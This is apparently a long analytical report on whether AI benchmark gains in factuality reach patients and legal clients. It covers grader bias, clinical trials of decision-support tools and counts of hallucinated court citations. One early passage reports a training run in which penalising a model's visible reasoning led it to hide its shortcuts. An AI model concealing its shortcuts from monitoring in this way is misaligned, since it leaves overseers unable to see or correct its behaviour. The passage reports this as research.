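An AI grader makes mistakes, and these do little harm if they are equally common for both versions of a model. In Schultzberg's example of a real gain that looks like a loss, the grader at first recognizes 90% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, whichever version gave them. The old version is right 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2 points. The grader marks as correct 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones:

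$$\text{old: } 0.90 \times 63 + 0.05 \times 37 = 58.55$$

$$\text{new: } 0.90 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 35 = 60.25$$

The measured gain is 1.70 points, slightly less than the true one. Now suppose the grader recognizes only 87% of the new version's correct answers, perhaps because the new version phrases them in an unfamiliar way:

$$\text{new: } 0.87 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 35 = 58.30$$

The real gain of 2 points has become a measured loss of 0.25. In general,

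$$\text{measured gain} = \lambda \times \text{true gain} + \Delta_{\text{correct}} \times p - \Delta_{\text{wrong}} \times (1 - p)$$

where *p* is the new version's true accuracy and λ is the sum of the grader's two recognition rates for the old version minus 1 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85). The two Δ terms are the changes in how well the grader recognizes correct and wrong answers. In the example, the formula gives 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25.

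The opposite error is more worrying for a buyer. If both versions are right 63% of the time but the grader catches only 90% of the new version's wrong answers instead of 95%, the score rises by 1.85 points (0.05 × 37) with no gain in truthfulness. This could easily happen when a developer keeps whichever version the grader scores highest, because some versions will score well by having more convincing errors. A grader may also give higher scores to text from a model like itself, which Schultzberg calls self-preference.

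Training on a visible signal can also hide the behaviour the developer wanted to reduce. In October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced the shortcuts the model discussed openly, but unmentioned shortcuts became more common.

Moon's main AI grader agreed with human labels on 97.1% of 240 short replies, while a simpler text-matching program agreed on only 83.8%. Two of Moon's statistical conclusions changed when that program replaced the AI grader. But even high agreement with human labels can't show that a grader is equally accurate on two versions of a model. Suppose it recognizes 90% of correct answers from one version and 87% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, people would have to mark about 2,800 answers from each version.

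### What better tests repair

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that testers know about these problems and have already dealt with several. For example, keeping questions private largely prevents leaks. A developer can still train a model on similar questions, but that is a problem only if the model learns the style of the test instead of the facts. However, keeping questions private makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because outsiders can't check it.

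Giving credit for abstention fixes much of the guessing problem. If the image test subtracted one point per error, GPT-5's score of 37.7% without images would fall to about −25, assuming it answered every question, and GPT-4o would probably score higher because of its refusals. But a single penalty can't suit both a drafted letter and a chemotherapy dose, and Moon's results suggest that just stating a different penalty won't make a model adapt.

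A hospital could instead apply the threshold outside the model, with software that blocks any answer below a chosen level of confidence. Moon tried this too, and it worked well at a 50% threshold when the software had been trained to interpret the model's confidence on the same kind of questions. When it was trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line. Moving from trivia to patients would be a much bigger change than moving between sets of trivia.

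Harder and longer tasks are the best answer to tests that have become too easy or too unlike real work, but they also make grading less reliable. HalluHard's grader agreed with people on only 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and the two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The annotators needed around 10 hours to check about 120 claims from research papers. At that pace, checking 2,800 claims from each of two versions would take more than 450 hours.

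Unequal grading therefore remains a problem, and it is likely to be worst in the realistic tests that hospitals and law firms should otherwise prefer. Developers could reduce it by using several unrelated graders, keeping at least one of them out of training, and having people check a large number of answers before claiming a gain of a point or two. A gain of 20 points is much safer to trust, because small differences in grading could not produce it.

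Some errors, such as made-up references, take little judgement to grade. HalluHard's grader agreed with people 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was real, but a lawyer still has to decide whether a cited case supports the argument.

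## Whether gains have reached patients and clinicians

Researchers depend less on graders when they can record patient outcomes, but few studies of language models have done so. The most complete evidence is about AI Consult, the GPT-4o assistant used in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics. In one large study, physicians checked clinicians' notes for errors. A randomized trial then followed patients for two weeks.

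AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. Whenever the clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning that the clinician can open or ignore, and red shows a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinicians, mostly clinical officers with about three years of training, make every decision themselves.

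### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to clinicians within each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, but its breakdown adds up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

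A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, they found fewer errors of every kind in the group with AI Consult:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
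| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

These error rates are very high, but most of the errors seem to have made little difference to how patients felt. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

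Some of the apparent improvement may also have come from fuller notes, which can make the same treatment look better. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than those of colleagues without it. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error (kappa 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because another language model had helped to shape the notes.

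Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable guide, because those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic may be satisfied, so a clinic that judged a model by how many patients went elsewhere could prefer the worse prescriber.

The benefit also changed while the model, GPT-4o, stayed the same, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the change. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%). Penda then made the software faster, adjusted the alerts, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. The intervals overlap, but the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed around 40% among clinicians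 who couldn't see the alerts.

Also in the first month, an infant died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not always appear on screen at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### Harmful advice without hallucinations

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an earlier version of the tool, using 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Physicians found hallucinations in 50 visits (3.4%) and actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Even if every visit with a hallucination also had a harmful recommendation, at least 65 visits had harmful recommendations but no hallucination. Eliminating hallucinations would therefore have left harmful recommendations in more than half of the 115 visits.

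The reviewers seem to have used "hallucination" narrowly, since most cases involved misread abbreviations or drug names. A broader factuality test might have caught some of the other bad advice, though not harmful omissions.

Clinicians let 67 of the harmful recommendations into their final notes, even though they changed nothing in 62% of visits. But the tool helped them fully remove a risk from their first draft in 118 visits. That looks like a net benefit, unless the added risks were more serious than the ones removed.

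### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (published June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the newer version at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

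Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted results can disagree about whether the tool helps because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic saw 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of the tool, the raw comparison will make the tool look worse than it is. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

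Treatment failure was too rare for the trial to give a more precise estimate. Only 196 of its more than 9,000 patients had a treatment failure. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and detecting smaller effects requires far more patients. The table gives the approximate number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using the trial's own adjustment for similarity between patients of the same clinician.

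| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 16,000 |
| 1.74% | 64,000 |

The last row shows what we would expect if treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study. At the trial's rate, enrolling that many patients would have taken about three years. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the earlier study, because it would probably have missed the effect even if the full reduction in errors had reached patients.

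Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by two outside academics, who estimated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. They found no sign that the tool harmed anyone, but caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

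In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston gives another reason for the small effect. Many conditions in primary care clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. A better model might make a more visible difference in a hospital, where more patients are in danger.

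Across 2,000 visits, the trial's reviewers were more likely to judge clinicians' decisions appropriate when the clinicians had the tool. The odds were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But when the researchers checked particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, they found no clear improvement. That comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

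Clinicians did not use much of the tool's advice. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 outputs with red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. This is the reverse of automation bias, and a more accurate model would do little to change it unless clinicians also came to trust the model more.

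The control group may also have performed better than clinicians who had never seen the tool. Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult for weeks. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool gradually learned to avoid the mistakes that set off red alerts, and those who were later in the control group may have kept that habit.

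### Three judgements of the same care in Nigeria

In both Kenyan studies, the clearest improvements were in ratings by reviewers who had read the notes but never met the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such reviewers agree with other judges.

At two clinics in Kano, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from an unnamed language model. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. Academic physicians reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen because the clinic physician had considered the first plan especially harmful or rated the two plans very differently. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and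 anaemia provided a third way to assess the plans.

The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Judge | Measure | Before the model's feedback | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plans with any error | 63% | −16 (−24 to −7) |
| On-site physicians, the same 59 | Plans with any error | 93% | −4 (−13 to 6) |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plans with any error | 64% | −1 (−4 to 2) |
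| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |

The academics saw a clear improvement, while the on-site physicians saw little or none. Part of that gap could be chance, since the comparison covered only 59 patients. But Abaluck and colleagues traced much of it to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's feedback changed the health workers' plans for these patients, and the academics expected a much larger benefit from the changes than the on-site physicians did.

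It is hard to say who was right. The academics had four more years of training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the pills. The patients' rates of stroke and heart attack over the following years could settle the question, but the study ended long before then.

The laboratory tests also cast doubt on using the on-site physicians as a standard. Of 49 patients whose blood test indicated anaemia, the physicians had ordered the test for only four. Grading the model by its agreement with these physicians would have penalized it for suggesting a test that many patients needed. But the model was bad at identifying those patients. After its feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one was positive. Testing patients at random would have found about three. The feedback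 did reduce the share of patients who had unnecessary malaria tests, from 52% to about 48%.

The health workers were supposed to accept only advice they agreed with, but they followed bad advice almost as often as good advice. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. GPT-5 classified the suggestions, so these figures are approximate. The health workers still said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care.

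If reviewers in Kenya were as generous as the academics in Kano, the 13% reduction in treatment errors is probably too high. But the tools and clinicians were different, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

### When the user is a member of the public

A clinician can correct some of a model's mistakes and supply information it needs, but many people consult a chatbot alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

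When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (1.45 to 2.13).

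Raman and colleagues broke down the gap between 95% and 34% by changing one condition at a time:

| Who writes, and what counts as the answer | Relevant condition named | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full description, model's reply | 95% | |
| Patient's single message, model's reply | 83% | 12 |
| Patient's longer conversation, model's replies | 64% | 19 |
| Patient's longer conversation, patient's final answer | 34% | 30 |

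The first two drops, which total 31 points, come from failures of task assumptions. The last 30 points were lost because an outcome assumption about what people do with the replies failed. Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not apply to other studies.

Users' decisions explain only part of the last 30 points. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Users' final lists were 39% relevant, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. A model can score 95% on a test that gives credit for one relevant condition even if it also lists wrong ones. A benchmark that penalized wrong conditions would have exposed part of the problem before anyone used the model.

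In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message also lacked information the model needed. But similar messages could produce very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same way, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for human participants in testing for such failures, though they would be cheaper. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its success on a scenario also did not predict how hard people would find that scenario.

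The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill, and someone with a real headache might read the replies more carefully or panic. The models tested also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models will probably do better on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

### Better results on written cases

Language models have helped clinicians most clearly in tests without patients. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 58 physicians, all trained to use such models, worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5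 points higher than the physicians who used it.

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* also reports a significant benefit from GPT-4o on written cases, in a randomized trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. The models' answers scored higher than local clinicians' on every measure, and each cost less than a five-hundredth as much. The models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda, the local language, but still higher than the clinicians. According to The Borgen Project, the study simulated a health worker phoning for advice and accepting the first answer, and the researchers acknowledged that real exchanges often go back and forth.

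These results are strong evidence that the models have knowledge that clinicians lack, but much weaker evidence that patients benefit. A written case already contains the relevant facts, which a clinician seeing a patient has to find by asking and examining. The gain of 27.5 points in Pakistan was far larger than any gain in the Kenyan clinics, where patients were waiting and clinicians left most red alerts at least partly unaddressed.

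### From detected cancers to later ones

Breast screening is a better example of following a proxy through to a later outcome, although the AI reads images and isn't a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI read half of the mammograms, and two radiologists without AI read the rest.

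The proxy was cancer detection at screening. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Any automation bias did not cancel out this benefit. AI also reduced their workload, with interim results showing 44% fewer readings.

But finding more cancers helps only if it prevents later harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the woman has noticed symptoms. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

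For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening and doctors diagnosed 26 later. In an equally large group with AI, the numbers would be about 95 and 23, which is some 21 more detections at screening but only about 3 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 18 women may still benefit from earlier treatment, but some may have had cancers that would never have troubled them. Counting deaths would help distinguish these cases, but it would take many more years.

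This trial was still more informative than any of those with language models. Its outcome was also rare, but it had about eleven times as many women as the Kenyan trial had patients.

### No comparison of a better model with a worse one

Nearly all of these studies compared people who had a model with people who didn't. None tested what happens when a more truthful model replaces a less truthful one.

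The study by Bean and colleagues comes closest because it randomly assigned people to three different models. Without a user, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 did so 48.8% of the time, yet people using either model did not do significantly better or worse than the control group. Most of the 16-point difference between these models seems to have disappeared by the time people made their decisions. But the models differed in many ways besides accuracy, and three models are far too few to estimate how well a score predicts outcomes.

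Bean and colleagues also compared users' results with the models' accuracy on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and found almost no correlation. There were 30 data points, one for each of the three models on each of the ten scenarios, so the comparison mostly tested whether exam scores predict which topics people will struggle with, rather than which model they should use.

Without a direct comparison, the Kenyan trial can't show which side is right. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o was an old model and that GPT-6 Astra would have prevented more treatment failures. A sceptic could reply that clinicians ignored much of GPT-4o's good advice and would ignore better advice too. Even a large benefit would not have proved that factuality scores matter, because the tool might have helped mainly by reminding clinicians to record a patient's temperature.

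A model with a higher factuality score could have made AI Consult worse if it responded more slowly, since factuality benchmarks don't measure response time. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Slower reasoning models do better on difficult health questions, but Korom and colleagues found that clinicians needed the advice before they had explained the next steps to the patient, because it was awkward to change course afterward.

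Cost doesn't fully explain why nobody has compared an older model with a newer one in clinical use. AI Consult can run on any model, so Penda could randomly assign clinicians to one or the other. If the newer model cut treatment errors by a further 13%, from 49% of visits to about 43%, physicians would need to review about 1,400 visits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, fewer than they reviewed in 2025. The result would still depend on the judgments of physicians who had only read the notes, and in Nigeria such physicians gave the model its most favourable assessment.

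## Whether gains have reached lawyers, clients and courts

Law ought to be easier to study than medicine because some of the harm from bad AI output, such as false citations, is on the public record. But bad output can also hurt clients in ways that are much harder to observe.

| Outcome | Who could notice it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A false citation in a filing | A clerk, the opponent or the judge | Within days or weeks |
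| A missed or outdated authority | An opponent or judge who happens to know of it | At a hearing, on appeal or never |
| Wrong advice that a client acts on | The client, or a later lawyer | Often years later, or never |
| The result for the client | Everyone, but nobody sees how the case would have gone otherwise | When the matter ends |

When a lawyer files a false citation, the opponent wastes time looking for the case, the judge may have to hold a hearing, and the lawyer may have to pay sanctions. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Counting false citations in drafts comes close to measuring this harm, missing only whether anyone catches them before filing.

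But citations can be false in more than one way. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that testers should check whether an authority supports the claim in the relevant court on the relevant date. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and learned from the other side that it contained made-up quotations. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so it would have passed a test that counted only fake quotations.

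### What vendors promised and what Stanford found in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the US. In late 2023 both began selling tools that search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

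Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

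| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer. All three legal research tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so searching a database before answering helped.

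LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents, but those documents didn't always support the answer. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, while linking to a real case. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to spot them.

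The vendors disputed the results. LawNext (2024) pointed out that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, while the executive's "nearly zero" claim was about Westlaw's research tool. That was a fair criticism, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the research tool three times. When they got access, they found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the others. LexisNexis replied that it had promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection".

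Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). That figure and the study's 42% could both be right. If about seven in eight customer questions were routine and the rest were like the study's, the tool would average 90% by answering 97% of the routine questions and 42% of the others correctly. Nobody outside the company could check the actual mix of questions.

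### Newer tests of legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialized products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other and that none did worse than the lawyers. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that its product was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

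These results may overstate how well legal AI performs overall, because vendors could choose whether to take part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results.

The market leaders did badly on a test published in March 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Always answering yes would have been right half the time. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the relevant provisions but also reported 596 that didn't apply. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 that didn't apply, but found just 29% of the relevant ones. A lawyer who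 relied on it would have missed the rest, and a hallucination rate would not have counted those omissions.

The answer key came from a compilation that takes teams of federal attorneys more than six months to produce, and the attorneys had missed some provisions. Correcting for these omissions raised the measured accuracy of STARA, a tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so those scores are probably somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information.

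Westlaw's measured accuracy was 42% in 2024 and 58% in 2026, but the questions and the products differed, so these figures don't show that its accuracy rose. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem across the whole field, where each study tests particular tools on a particular task at one point in time.

Giving old and new models the same questions is a better way to look for progress. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took passages in which a court cites an earlier case, removed the description of that case's holding (what the court decided), and asked models to pick the right holding from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, still picked a holding in 86% of those passages, compared with 67% for OpenAI's newer small model, GPT-6 Luna,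 and 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model in the test. This is real progress, but the failure rate is still high. The models were mostly small and cheap, ran with little reasoning and had no search tool, so the strongest systems may do much better.

Accuracy on the standard version of the test only roughly predicted how often a model picked a wrong holding when none was right. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate than Mistral Small (75% against 71%) but made this mistake more often (81% against 65%). Across the six general models, the correlation between accuracy and wrong picks is about −0.85, but it weakens to about −0.5 without Gemini.

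Other results are less encouraging. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that false citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The series ends well before GPT-6 Astra. In HalluHard, web search helped less with legal questions than with medical ones.

A firm may gain as much from a second check as from a better model. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. But lawyers would have had to review 12.7% of items unnecessarily, up from 3.0%.

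### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning. It compared work done with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model), with Vincent AI (a legal tool that searches documents), and without AI. According to LawNext (2025), 127 students completed six assignments, and both tools substantially improved quality in four of them. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the six.

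The trial also counted hallucinations, and the two tools differed. AI World describes the rate with Vincent AI as roughly the same as without AI, while o1-preview improved the depth of students' analysis but introduced new hallucinations. A firm that chose between models by the quality of the analysis could end up with more false statements in its work. vLex, which sells Vincent AI, advertised "even fewer" hallucinations "than humans" in *Ready for Primetime* (2025). With at most about 250 pieces of work per condition, the trial was probably too small to establish that difference.

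How a tool presents its output also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant parts of a complaint cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The paper's own randomized trial tested an assistant for reviewing debt-collection cases in which the court may rule for the creditor by default. People using the assistant, which provided highlights and citations, were faster and more accurate. This task is closer to a court's work than a student essay is, and an error could make someone liable for a debt they don't owe.

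The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that in a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, students who used AI early in an assignment did better later without it. The trial involved about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. This is some evidence against the fear that AI weakens lawyers' own skills, but one assignment can't show what years of reliance would do.

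None of these trials involved a client whose case could be won or lost. They also provide little evidence about the effect of replacing one model with a better one, apart from the comparison of o1-preview with Vincent AI.

### Counting false citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists legal decisions in cases where AI produced false material, usually fake citations. The list had 212 cases in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), 1,545 on June 4, 2026 (TinyApps, 2026, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*), and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

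These are worldwide totals. A trade press figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 was probably the worldwide total too, because Vaquill (2026) found only 1,492 US cases on the list in October.

The total can only rise, so the number of new cases each quarter is more informative. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. In April, when the rate was still rising, Charlotin told OPB that the problem existed because AI was "just too good — but not perfect". He largely credits better models and tools for the decline since then, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

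The case counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as the list is completed. The list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier quarters. Some of this autumn's cases will likewise not be added until next year.

The kinds of false citation may also be changing. Demir found that in 933 of the 2,203 cases listed on October 19, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US appeals court noted in February that the problem now often involves false quotes or statements of law. Judges are less likely to notice such errors than a case that doesn't exist, so a falling count could partly reflect errors that are harder to see.

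### Why the count can rise while models improve

The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times f \times u \times d$$

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *f* is the share of drafts that contain a fabrication, *u* is the share of those that nobody checks, and *d* is the share of the resulting incidents that a court notices and records. A better model lowers *f*, but the other three can rise at the same time. In this invented example, courts notice everything, so *d* is 1:

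| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Drafts with a fabrication | 4% | 1% |
| Share of those that nobody checks | 20% | 40% |
| Incidents | 80 | 200 |
| Incidents per 1,000 filings | 8 | 4 |

Incidents have risen two and a half times, although the risk per filing has halved. The model has improved fourfold, but people checking less cancels half of that benefit. If they had kept checking as before, there would have been 100 incidents.

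AI use in filings has grown, but it is unclear by how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. For federal courts, a study by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy put the share at about 18% in 2026, according to AI Directory. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used features such as vocabulary and sentence length to estimate a rise of 9.8 percentage points since AI tools appeared. A risk per filing calculated from these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

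People without lawyers are also filing a larger share of cases. Shah and Levy's paper, *Pro Se Automation*, reports that they brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, up from a long-standing level of about 11%. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases on Charlotin's list involve such people. This shift can raise the overall rate of false citations even if the rate falls in both groups. For example, if 0.2% of lawyers' AI-assisted filings and 2% of everyone else's contain a false citation, and people without lawyers make 10% of those filings, the overall rate is 0.38%. If both groups' rates then fall by a quarter while the share from people without lawyers grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to about 0.56%.

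The evidence that people check less as models improve is weaker. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. If people learn to check because they come across fabrications, fewer will learn as fabrications become rarer. But the explanation could run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications.

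### What would turn the counts into rates

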